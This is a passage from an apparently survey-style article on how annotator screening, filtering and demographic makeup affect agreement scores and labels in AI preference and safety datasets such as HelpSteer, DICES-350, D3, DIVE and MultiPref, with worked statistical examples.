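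These are worst cases because the groups differ a lot and the researchers side entirely with one of them. Screened annotators do not always agree more than unscreened ones, as the InstructGPT comparison showed. But the calculation is a reason to ask what a screening test contains, as well as how many people passed it.

One way to reduce the problem is to test annotators only on items that hardly anyone disputes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a preliminary round for two subjective labeling tasks, in which annotators from Prolific judged the same material. The researchers then chose check questions from the items with very high agreement. In one task, 13 or 14 of 15 annotators had given the same answer to each chosen question. Someone who misses such a question has probably misunderstood the task. But this method measures agreement only within the preliminary pool. If 90%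 of that pool had come from group A, an item on which groups A and B disagree could sometimes have passed as clear.

### Milder ways to raise agreement

Most projects use ordinary quality controls rather than deliberately filtering people by opinion, but some of these controls have a similar, weaker effect. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed papers that introduced datasets and found that 18% used a qualification test, 18% trained their annotators, 13% removed some annotators and 9% filtered by agreement. The true figures may be higher, since projects can use such measures without reporting them.

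Training moves people's answers closer together (p and q in the formula) without changing who is in the pool. This happens partly because training explains the task, but annotators can also pick up a shared style of rating. HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, used one vendor for English-language, science and coding tasks and another for multilingual tasks. The first vendor's annotators often said that one response was clearly better, while the second vendor's more often reported a slight preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments. They also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between responses.

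Qualifying annotators by kappa is closer to the screening test above. Cohen's kappa is a chance-corrected agreement score for two annotators, and its values are interpreted like alpha's. A project may admit only candidates whose kappa with the researchers, or with a set of reference answers, exceeds some threshold. How much this selects for opinion depends on how many test items are contested, which the threshold doesn't show.

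*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these controls. Its 14 annotators, all Bangladeshi undergraduates, labeled the sentiment of about 200,000 online comments from the period of Bangladesh's 2024 uprising. After training, candidates needed a kappa of at least 0.65 to begin the main task. All 14 passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81, so the threshold excluded nobody. The more important selection probably happened earlier, when the project recruited only undergraduates to judge comments about an uprising that students had led. During the main task, the project paused and retrained annotators whose agreement on check items fell too low.

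Two annotators judged each comment, and they agreed on 78.4% of comments. Senior annotators adjudicated the other 21.6%, so the final dataset has one label for every comment, even where the original annotators disagreed. Two senior annotators who had not taken part in adjudication later matched the final labels on 94.2% of a sample. This is good evidence that the project applied its standard consistently, but weaker evidence about how Bangladeshis in general would read the comments, since a supporter of the fallen government might interpret some of the sarcasm differently. The annotators' politics may have mattered less than they would in a task about values, because they were judging a comment's tone and not whether they agreed with it.

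Dropping annotators who disagree with the rest is riskier, because unusual answers can come from carelessness, poor training or a minority view. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators had an exact agreement of 0.62 on whether texts contained stigma. In the next round, a new annotator joined two of the experienced ones, and agreement fell to 0.39. The newcomer's chance-corrected agreement with the other two was only 0.08 and 0.11. The newcomer may have needed more practice, or may have had a different idea of what counts as stigma. A rule that removes the annotator with the lowest agreement would restore the higher score in either case. (Filtering people by whether they contradict themselves avoids part of this problem, as it doesn't compare them with a majority.)

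### What happens when contested items disappear

Discarding contested items can raise agreement even when every annotator stays in the pool. NVIDIA was unusually open about how much it removed from HelpSteer2, another of its datasets. About 1,000 US annotators scored responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale. At least three people scored each response, and two more were added if the first three scores differed widely. NVIDIA kept the three scores closest together.

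In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the weighted kappa for helpfulness, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA and its vendor clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and kept only the closest scores. NVIDIA then dropped about 10% of samples because their remaining scores differed by more than two points, and kappa reached 0.791. Altogether, the filtering removed about half of all annotations, so the published kappa measures agreement only among those that remained.

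The effect of filtering is easier to separate from the effect of better instructions in a companion dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The raw weighted kappa was 0.489. Keeping the three closest judgments and dropping tasks where these still spanned more than two points raised it to 0.843. Also dropping tasks where the average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, take this as a sign that removing outliers effectively improves agreement.

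Filtering out items on which annotators disagree does raise measured agreement, but it would also do so on meaningless data. Suppose three annotators ignore the responses and each choose one of the six scores at random. In 60 of the 216 equally likely combinations, the three scores lie within two points of each other. If a developer keeps only those items, weighted kappa is about 0.83. Also dropping the items that average to roughly zero raises it to about 0.86. Both values are nearly the same as the published kappas.

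With five annotators, the two-point filter can't reject anything. At least three of any five scores must be on the same side of zero, and scores on the same side are never more than two points apart, so three annotators will always seem to agree.

NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not answering at random. Their raw kappa was well above zero, and the two-point filter removed only 10% of tasks, whereas it would remove 72% if each task had three random answers. The kappa after filtering is not evidence of this, because it would be high even if the annotators had answered at random.

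HelpSteer3-Preference had over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and its kappa was 0.890, slightly higher than the 0.878 from the US annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference. But Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of filter before calculating the score, and they credit the filter with some of the high agreement. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether widening the pool reduced consensus, or whether people in 77 countries want the same things from a chatbot.

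Filtering can also favor items whose annotators happened to be similar. In the earlier pool, split evenly between A and B, three annotators are assigned to each item at random. All three come from the same group on 25% of items, but those items account for 61% of the unanimous verdicts because people in the same group agree much more often. A developer who keeps only unanimous items would mostly keep items judged by only one group. Some of those items would have been contested if three other people had judged them.

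### When higher agreement is a real improvement

A good reason to screen annotators is that some do not read the items. The formula can treat these careless annotators as a group that chooses option 1 half the time. If 31% of a pool clicks at random and everyone else chooses option 1 with probability 0.9, pairwise agreement is 65%. In this case the unscreened pool understates consensus, and removing the careless annotators corrects the figure to 82%, the true agreement among people who considered the item.

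The 31% comes from a real recruitment exercise in *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022), which tested 200 Mechanical Turk annotators to judge document summaries. One instruction asked them to ignore the task and select specific answers, and 62 failed to do so. Excluding them raised the average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. This attention check doesn't test taste or values, so the higher score is hard to object to.

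The rest of the selection process is harder to interpret. To continue, annotators had to match the researchers' ratings of three summaries on six qualities, with at most one mistake. Only 26 of the 200 succeeded, and 12 of those finished a further task that took about an hour. Pairs of the selected annotators reached a kappa as high as 0.55, while three researchers who did the hour-long task reached only 0.268. Despite this agreement, the selected annotators matched expert judgments less well than the researchers had hoped, and the researchers concluded that the annotators needed more training in correctness.

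NVIDIA can defend its filtering in a similar way, with better evidence that the data is useful. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the response that the benchmark's makers marked as better. The same base model scored 79.1% when trained on OpenAssistant and 73.9% on HH-RLHF. HelpSteer2 also had newer prompts and stronger responses, so filtering can't explain the whole difference. RewardBench covers mathematics, coding and safety, with one accepted answer per item. Cleaner labels should help a model pick that answer, but a high score doesn't mean that the discarded judgments were wrong. Errors contributed to only about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sorted by hand.

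*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) recommends reducing errors through better training and design, but keeping disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or different views. An agreement score can't separate errors from this kind of disagreement, so developers need other evidence, such as an attention check, before deciding that a dissenting annotator is bad.

Some tasks need a single standard even though people disagree about it. For example, a social media company wants its moderation model to apply its content policy in every case. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, use the term prescriptive annotation for labeling in which annotators set their own views aside and apply the belief written in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own views, so the dataset works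 like a detailed survey.

Under a prescriptive approach, disagreement suggests that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, so agreement is a reasonable, if noisy, measure of quality. Under a descriptive approach, agreement mostly indicates how much the question divides people, so a dataset with low agreement may be excellent if opinion really is divided.

Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 to judge the same 200 tweets. One group answered whether they personally found each tweet hateful, and agreed 73.9% of the time. A second group received detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time. A control group received only a short definition of hate speech and agreed 72.5% of the time. Its members also tended to disagree about the same tweets as the group that gave personal opinions, which suggests that annotators with only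 a brief definition fall back on their own views.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the annotators explain a 20-point gap. The guidelines produced nearly all of it. An agreement rate of 93.7% would result if about 97% of annotators gave the same answer on every post, but that doesn't mean 97% personally found the same posts hateful.

The makeup of the pool should matter less in a prescriptive project, because good guidelines bring p and q closer together. Who writes the guidelines matters more. Röttger and colleagues consider this an advantage because people can read the guidelines and challenge the belief in them, but can't inspect the assumptions that a pool happens to share. They also warn that guidelines always leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment. The worst projects fall between prescriptive and descriptive. They ask for personal preferences,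 train and filter annotators until they agree, and then present the result as what humans prefer.

### Does agreement carry over to another group?

*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a team that works hard to reach agreement has found the best reading of the task, one that other careful people would also reach. Six pairs of researchers rated chatbot responses from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, starting from the same one-sentence definitions. Each pair then developed its own rules for difficult cases, much as courts in different countries build up different precedents.

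Two pairs had to keep discussing and re-rating the same 50 items until their average kappa passed 0.7, then repeat the process with new items, and both succeeded. The other four pairs moved to new items after every discussion, and none reached 0.7. Researchers generally agreed more with their own partner than with members of other pairs.

Recordings of the discussions help explain why. For information content, one pair considered how specific a response was, while another considered its length and whether it was factually correct. For humanlikeness, two pairs judged the response without its context. They could give a high score to a response that merely repeated an earlier line, since a human could have written that line. Two other pairs considered the context and gave such responses low scores. All of these rules are defensible, and a pair that followed any of them consistently would look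 reliable.

The researchers then gave each pair's guidelines to annotators on Mechanical Turk. For the two pairs that had reached the threshold, ten candidates took a screening test for each set of guidelines, and only those whose average kappa with the researchers exceeded 0.7 could continue. Three qualified under one set and four under the other. On the full set of 400 items, the average kappa among those who qualified, across the three qualities, was only about 0.22 and 0.36, respectively. A high score on the short screening test evidently didn't guarantee high agreement later, and some candidates may have passed partly by luck.

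Among the annotators who used the other four sets of guidelines, kappa for humanlikeness averaged 0.37 between annotators using the same set and 0.22 between those using different sets. For information content, the averages were 0.31 and 0.22. For appropriateness, they differed little, at 0.42 and 0.38, and annotators using different sets sometimes agreed more than those using the same one.

The study is small and concerns the quality of conversation rather than moral values. The researchers were all co-authors of the same paper, so they were probably more alike than two groups from different countries would be. That makes their divergence more striking, as it arose mostly from separate discussions. Appropriateness is an encouraging exception, because all six pairs independently took it to mean roughly that a response made sense in context, and so agreement reached in one group largely carried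 over to the others. Agreement carried over much less where the pairs had to invent their own rules.

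## When people from different groups judge the same items, how far do they split along group lines?

The two-group calculations above used invented values, such as 90% of group A and 20% of group B choosing the same option. To find out how far real groups differ, researchers need many people from each group to judge the same items. Few datasets include this, because collecting dozens of judgments per item is expensive.

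### Measuring whether a group hangs together

GRASP, the method that Prabhakaran and colleagues developed for such data, compares two kinds of agreement. In-group agreement is Krippendorff's alpha among the members of one group. Cross-group agreement is a similar chance-corrected score, but each pair consists of one member and one person outside the group. Their ratio is the Group Association Index:

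index = in-group agreement / cross-group agreement.

An index of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. If women agreed with each other at 0.25 and with everyone else at 0.20, their index would be 1.25. An index below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, which can happen when a label such as "Asian" covers people with quite different views.

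A small group can seem united by chance. Standard significance tests don't check for this well because they treat every judgment as independent, while in these datasets one person supplies dozens or hundreds. GRASP instead uses a permutation test, which keeps each person's judgments together but shuffles the demographic profiles among people, so a White man's profile may end up attached to a Black woman's judgments. It recalculates the score after each of many shuffles. If the real score is more extreme than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Some groups will still pass a 5% threshold by chance when researchers test dozens of them, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also mark which results survive a correction for multiple tests.

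### Chatbot safety in DICES-350

DICES-350 contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe responses. A pool of 123 US annotators checked every conversation for 16 kinds of problem, such as unfair bias and misinformation. If an annotator found any of these problems, the conversation counted as unsafe for that annotator. Prabhakaran and colleagues dropped 19 annotators whom the dataset's makers considered unreliable, which left 104 judgments on each conversation.

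No age or gender group had a significant index on its own. The three age groups had indices between 0.97 and 1.05, while men had 1.07 and women 0.92. Among racial groups, only Latino annotators stood out, at 1.139. The differences were larger when the researchers combined race with gender. White men had an index of 1.262, Latinas 1.196 and Black women 1.130, whereas White women had 0.752 and Asian women 0.540. White men agreed with each other partly because they were more lenient. They called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often in the whole pool. White women were much less united, so an analysis that grouped all White annotators together, or all men and all women, would miss the pattern.

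These figures come from very few people. The dataset has nine White men and nine Asian women, so recruiting a few different people could change the indices a lot. Of the five race-and-gender results, only the one for White men remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Agreement was also low within every group. Latinas agreed with each other most, with an alpha of 0.238, and Asian women least, with 0.073. The index of 1.262 for White men is the ratio of their in-group agreement (0.218) to their cross-group agreement (0.173). *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), which kept all 123 annotators, reports an overall alpha of 0.241. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that alpha corrects too much for the large share of "safe" answers. Their other measures showed considerably more agreement, but two White men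 still often disagreed about the same conversation.

### Offensiveness across eight regions

D3, later published as D3CODE, covers far more people. Its 4,309 annotators from 21 countries rated 4,554 social media comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (extremely offensive). The researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as offensive. At least three people from each of eight regions judged each comment.

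| Region | Annotators | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 530 | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.361 |
| North America | 551 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.307 |
| Western Europe | 552 | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.222 |
| Arab culture | 516 | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.174 |
| Latin America | 549 | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.152 |
| Oceania | 517 | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.145 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 554 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.043 |
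| Sinosphere (China and its cultural neighbors) | 540 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.002 |

The first three indices remain significant after correction for multiple tests, and the next three are significant only without it. With about 500 people per region, this is much better evidence of group patterns than DICES-350 provides. But the agreement scores are even lower, and dividing one small number by another can make a modest difference look large. For sub-Saharan Africa, the two alphas differ by 0.038. Chance disagreement on a yes-or-no question is at most 50%, so this difference means at most about two extra matches per hundred pairs if chance disagreement is similar in both comparisons.

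The last two regions show no clear pattern as a whole, partly because their members differ among themselves. In the Indian cultural sphere, adults aged 18 to 30 had an index of 0.634 and those aged 30 to 50 had 0.601, so people in each group agreed more with outsiders than with one another. In the Sinosphere, people over 50 had an index of 2.225 and those aged 30 to 50 had 0.405, and the two nearly cancel out in the regional figure. A developer who filled a quota for either region without considering age could get quite different answers depending on the ages of the people who signed up.

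### Do the same groups stand out elsewhere?

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) applied the same index to a later dataset, DIVE, which covers the safety of AI-generated images. The researchers recruited a balanced sample of 637 annotators from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Annotators from between 20 and 30 of these combinations judged each of 1,000 images, chosen partly because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Overall alpha was 0.24, about as low as in DICES-350.

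If the patterns in DICES-350 reflected stable differences in how groups think about safety, they should mostly reappear in DIVE. The table compares the five race-and-gender groups that stood out in DICES-350.

| Group | Index in DICES-350 (conversations) | People in DICES-350 | Index in DIVE (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.262 | 9 | 1.02 |
| Latinas | 1.196 | 12 | 1.03 |
| Black women | 1.130 | 16 | 1.12 |
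| White women | 0.752 | 16 | 1.14 |
| Asian women | 0.540 | 9 | 1.15 (South Asian), 1.05 (East Asian) |

Only the figure for Black women is similar in DICES-350 and DIVE. In DIVE, the patterns for White men and Latinas nearly vanish, and those for White and Asian women reverse. Images may divide people differently from conversations, and DIVE splits Asian annotators into two groups. But DIVE has roughly 60 people in each group, so the simplest explanation is that several of the DICES-350 results were imprecise. The DICES-350 results therefore don't establish that White men everywhere share a distinctive view of safety.

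The most reliable pattern in DIVE was among Black annotators, whose index of 1.12 holds after the correction. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), an earlier report on the study, gives the underlying scores as 0.257 within the group and 0.230 with everyone else. The pattern was strongest among younger Black annotators, with an index of 1.39 for those aged 18 to 27 and 1.30 for those aged 28 to 43, but only 1.06 for those aged 44 and over. DICES-350 could hardly have detected this, because some of its age and race combinations contain only two people.

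### Which groups do datasets and models resemble?

Earlier work compared groups' answers with existing labels instead of with each other. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries judge 600 items from two datasets, one about socially acceptable behavior and one about hate speech. They averaged each group's answers and correlated the averages with the datasets' labels. They concluded that datasets and models align most with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. On social acceptability, for example, the correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.45 for those from Latin America.

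Unequal group sizes may explain much of that gap. English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 judgments on the 300 acceptability items, or about 28 per item, while Latin America supplied 281, or about one per item. An average of 28 answers is less noisy than a single answer, so it tends to correlate better with other measures. Even if the Latin American volunteers had held the same average views as the English-speaking ones, the noise in single answers (their alpha was 0.33) would have lowered their correlation to about 0.44, almost exactly what the study found. The result is compatible with a Western tilt in the labels but is weak evidence for it.

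POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens's dataset, has less of this imbalance because its US sample was matched on sex, age and race. It became a standard dataset for testing whether demographics affect annotators' judgments, but later analyses disagree on the answer.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, asked which D3 annotators language models resemble. They used four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each model, they collected "ghost predictions", the labels it assigned that no human annotator had given to the same item. They summarized how badly these predictions fitted the human labels, summarized each annotator in a similar way, and measured how close each annotator was to the model. If a model resembled all groups equally, about 25% of each group would be among the quarter of annotators closest to it.

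When Lai and colleagues built the model's profile from three other datasets, the share was lowest for sub-Saharan African men aged 18 to 30, at about 22%, and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, at about 29%. The pattern held for all four models, which they take as a sign of a shared source. They suggest that the models' training text under-represents African views of what is offensive.

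This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. The African group has 169 members, so chance alone would typically move its share by about three points, and these two groups are the extremes of ten. The repeated comparisons all use the same annotators, so they aren't independent confirmations. With profiles built from D3 itself, the closest group changed from model to model, and for one model young sub-Saharan African men were slightly over-represented among the closest annotators. All of the models are far smaller than current commercial systems.

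### Does knowing someone's group help predict their answer?

If demographic groups differ, a model should presumably predict a person's labels better when it has that person's age, gender or education. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 US annotators. Their baseline model learned each annotator's habits from that person's other labels. They then added components shared by everyone in the same demographic group, one attribute at a time. As a control, they randomly reassigned people to groups of the same sizes.

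The real groups did not significantly improve prediction. For men, the accuracy score (macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 100) was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real ones and 67.6 with random ones. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. Results were similar for age, education and sexual orientation.

Orlikowski and colleagues connect this to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual does from what a group does on average. White annotators may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but it doesn't follow that a particular White annotator will. Even an accurate average can be a poor predictor of most members' judgments, because people within the group vary so much.

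This was a demanding test because the baseline already had each person's labels for other comments, and those labels would reflect any effect of age on that person's judgments. The researchers also tested only single attributes and a broad idea of toxicity, and they expect larger benefits when a text attacks the annotator's own group.

A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), removed the first of these problems. It trained a language model on five tasks, including the DICES-350 safety labels and POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. When the model had seen an annotator before, demographics improved its predictions a little and a unique ID improved them much more. When the annotator was new and the model had only demographics, they made almost no difference. The earlier gains came mostly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, for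 whom the profile worked like an ID.

The improvement from using IDs suggests that individuals have stable habits that their age, gender, race and education don't capture. If people's disagreements were mostly carelessness, knowing who gave a label would help little. In *Just a Strange Pic*, by Wang, Díaz and colleagues, comments from DIVE's annotators give some idea of what these habits might involve. Some people reacted to distorted faces or to images that didn't match their prompts, while others worried about danger to a child. Two people of the same age and ethnicity can easily differ in such reactions.

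Recent evidence that demographics matter depends heavily on which items the researchers test. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, split a hate speech dataset into training and test data in 1,400 ways. Giving a model the annotators' demographics tended to help when the annotators had mostly agreed on the training items but disagreed on the test items. In one favorable split, this raised the model's chance of ranking a hateful comment above a harmless one from 64.7% to 66.0%. Shuffled demographics gave 64.5%, so the gain came from the real profiles. In a less favorable split, real demographics made no difference.

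Another reason for mixed results is that an attribute's effects can cancel out across subgroups. *Who and What?* (2026) analyzed POPQUORN and the same hate speech dataset and found that no annotator characteristic had a reliable effect of its own, while features of the text mattered much more. But age and ideology had a strong combined effect in the hate speech data. Older people gave lower offensiveness ratings than younger people among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals. Comparing old and young annotators without accounting for politics would average these opposite effects together. By contrast, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports significant differences in politeness and offensiveness ratings by gender, age and education, with the largest by age. It used a chi-squared test on individual ratings, which can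 overstate significance when one person supplies many of them.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, report what looks like direct evidence that judgments are stable across groups. They asked 550 annotators, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, to choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Ten people judged each dilemma. American and English annotators each chose the assertive action 49% of the time, and people from elsewhere chose it 46% of the time. Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time, and men 43%. The largest age difference among these traits was also for empathy, at 47% for people under 35 and 41–42% for older groups.

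However, these averages over hundreds of dilemmas can hide disagreement about individual ones. If 80% of women and 20% of men favored the empathetic action in one dilemma, and the reverse was true in another, both groups would average 50%. The averages therefore show only that no large group was consistently more empathetic or assertive than another. The study also has little data from outside two culturally similar countries.

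### A weak predictor can still change the majority

The two sets of findings are compatible, and some come from the same data. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement about an item each demographic attribute explains. No attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES, the larger collection that includes DICES-350. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

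A difference as small as 3.1 points can reflect a sizable gap in opinion. In the mixing formula, a gap between two groups lowers a mixed pair's agreement by only the square of that gap, and the square root of 0.031 is about 0.18. So if two groups differ by 18 points on every item, for example 59% against 41%, mixed pairs will agree only about 3 points less often than same-group pairs.

Suppose 59% of group B and 41% of group A find a comment offensive. A guess that an annotator from B finds it offensive, based only on group membership, will be wrong 41% of the time. But a majority vote among 101 people from B would label the comment offensive about 97% of the time, compared with 3% for 101 people from A. With three annotators, the figures are 63% and 37%, so the label would depend heavily on which three people judged the comment.

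Wang and colleagues explain the difference by splitting each person's answer into three parts: what the whole population tends to think, a shift associated with the person's group, and everything particular to that person. The personal part is usually the largest, but it averages out because it differs in direction from person to person. If its variance is σ², its contribution to the average of n people has variance σ²/n. The group shift doesn't shrink like this if everyone in the pool comes from the same group.

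They also found that giving language models demographic profiles hardly improved predictions for individuals but clearly improved estimates for the whole pool. For models they prompted without further training, the average squared error of the pool estimates fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Some of this improvement may be mechanical, because a model given only the text is likely to make the same yes-or-no prediction for every annotator, which puts its predicted share of yes answers at 0% or 100%. Any profiles that made its answers vary would bring that share closer to a realistic one. A test with shuffled profiles would help show how much of the gain comes from the demographic information, though the argument about averaging doesn't depend on the result.

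A change in the pool's makeup flips the majority only on fairly close items. If group A's share of the pool differs from its share of the population by s, the vote shifts by s times the gap between the groups. For example, if the population is half A and half B, the pool is 90% A, and the gap is 18 points, the vote shifts by 0.4 × 18, or about 7 points. An item that splits the population 55–45 could then come out 48–52, but one that splits it 90–10 would still have a large majority. In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues used, about 17% of items were called offensive by between 40% and 60% of annotators, so a shift of this size would leave most labels unchanged.

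Pairwise agreement would barely change when the majority flips, going from 50.5% for a 55–45 split to 50.1% for a 48–52 split. For skews and gaps of this size, the makeup of the pool affects which side wins close items more than it affects how much consensus the dataset appears to contain.

In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five judgments per image from one group and five from everyone else, then looked for images that the group usually flagged as unsafe and the others usually passed. Among 450 images that might show bias, South Asian, Latino and Black annotators each flagged 24 to 28 (5–6%) that the others passed. White annotators tended the other way, passing 17 that the others flagged. Only about six people from each ethnic group had judged any one image, so repeated draws of five mostly reused the same people, and some of these reversals are probably luck. Luck alone is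 less likely to explain why three groups were consistently stricter and one more lenient.

Latino annotators in DIVE were among the groups that flagged extra images, even though their index of 0.99 would suggest no group pattern. The index can miss a group that is stricter than others, because the correction for chance largely removes differences in how often groups say "unsafe". Suppose group A flags 10% of the time on half the items and 40% on the rest, while group B flags 30% and 60%. B's rate is 20 points higher on both halves, and on the second half its majority verdict is "unsafe" while A's is "safe", yet B's index is only 0.96. An index near 1 therefore doesn't mean that a group would produce the same labels as everyone else.

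### Choosing what to balance

A quota variable is a trait, such as age or region, for which a developer decides in advance how many annotators to recruit from each group. Each new variable multiplies the number of groups to fill. DIVE's two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities made 30 combinations, so its 637 annotators averaged about 21 per combination. Developers therefore have to limit themselves to a few variables, and the evidence gives little reason to use the same ones for every task.

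Prabhakaran and colleagues propose ranking the possible ways to group annotators by the highest index that any group reaches under each. For DICES-350, this favors race combined with gender, and they suggest that age may matter less. In D3, region and age both matter. But taking the highest of many values rewards small groups with imprecise results, which is how nine White men came to top the DICES-350 ranking. The suggestion about age is also doubtful for safety tasks in general, since the strongest results in DIVE came from younger Black annotators. A high index is a good reason to recruit more people from a group and check again before setting a permanent quota.

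The items matter as much as the variables. In DIVE, ethnic differences were most visible for images that might show bias, and Cai and Zafarani found that demographics help mainly on contested items. A useful pilot would therefore have a broad pool judge a sample of contested items from the actual task, then compare the index, how often each group flags the items, and how often group majorities differ. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) locates specific disagreements by inferring the rules that seem to guide each group's safety labels. It finds that rules unique to one group tend to apply where that group's labels differ from those of other groups, but it does not claim that demographic identity causes the difference.

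Whether quotas are worthwhile also depends on how many people judge each item. In the example with the 90% pool, the skew shifts the vote by about 7 points. On a closely divided item, the typical sampling error in the vote is 50/√n points, which is 29 points with three annotators and 7 points with about 50. With three annotators per item, adding people will usually improve individual labels more than perfecting the quotas. But even with only three people per item, a consistent difference in strictness between groups matters for a statistic averaged over thousands of items, such as the share of responses that annotators consider unsafe, because it combines so many judgments.

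## What changes in preference data and models when the annotators change?

A different annotator pool can change the label on a single item, an average such as a model's win rate, or the behavior of a model trained on the data. One can change without the others. Hundreds of changed labels may cancel out in an average, and a small shift in an average may reorder models that were nearly tied. There is good evidence that averages differ between some groups and that reward models change when their labels do, but much less on how much a finished model changes when a developer replaces one group of annotators with another.

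### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

The MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it had 227 annotators, and two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field judged each comparison. MultiPref's makers assumed that annotators within each group would not vary, but *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items.

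When two annotators disagree, there is no majority, so the pool's label depends on a tie-breaking rule. Jha tried several rules, and the two pools named opposite winners on between 2.5% and 29.8% of items, depending on the rule. To avoid choosing a rule, the main analysis covers only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The pools gave different labels (first response, second response or tie) on 23.6% of these items, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha found similar figures for MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark that both its authors and recruited experts had judged. The two groups' labels differed on 30.5% of 246 comparable items, and they named opposite winners on 8.5%.

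Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because items on which each pair agrees are probably easier than the rest. But two unanimous pairs can contradict each other by chance, even if all four people come from the same pool. Suppose that on every item, each annotator has a 65% chance of choosing one response, 16% of choosing the other and 19% of calling a tie. Two annotators would then disagree 52% of the time. When both pairs were unanimous, their labels would differ on 23% of items and their winners would be opposite on 9.2%. These figures nearly match Jha's, although the experts and crowdworkers in this example have identical preferences.

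This calculation doesn't prove that the two pools agree, because real items are not all equally contested, but it does mean that the 9.2% can't be attributed to expertise without a further check. One way to check is to form two mixed pairs for each item, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If the mixed pairs contradict each other as often as the expert and crowdworker pairs do, the type of annotator is not the cause. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of only 0.268 for MultiPref, so individual annotators disagree enough that chance could produce many contradictions between pairs. Jha's result does establish that a label based on two people, even two who agree, often changes when two other people judge the item.

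### Why the ranking did not move

Jha also ranked MultiPref's six models by their average results, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical, as they were for MT-Bench's six models. MultiPref's ranking stayed the same even under the tie-breaking rule that produced opposite winners on 29.8% of items.

A model's win rate can stay nearly the same even when many labels change, because gains offset losses. If a model loses 300 wins and gains 290 others when the pool changes, its win rate hardly moves. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Given how often the labels differed, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. The shifts therefore probably include a real difference between the pools, although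 the tie-breaking rule may also have contributed.

Two neighboring models trade places only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that the difference in shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it follows a normal distribution, two models 4 points apart have about a 6% chance of swapping. Six evenly spaced models have five such gaps, so the chance of at least one swap is about 1 − 0.94⁵, or 27%, close to Jha's figure of 28%. Ten models spread over the same range would be 2.2 points apart, so each neighboring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. Jha puts the chance of at least one swap among the ten at 86%, and with 20 models a swap is almost certain.

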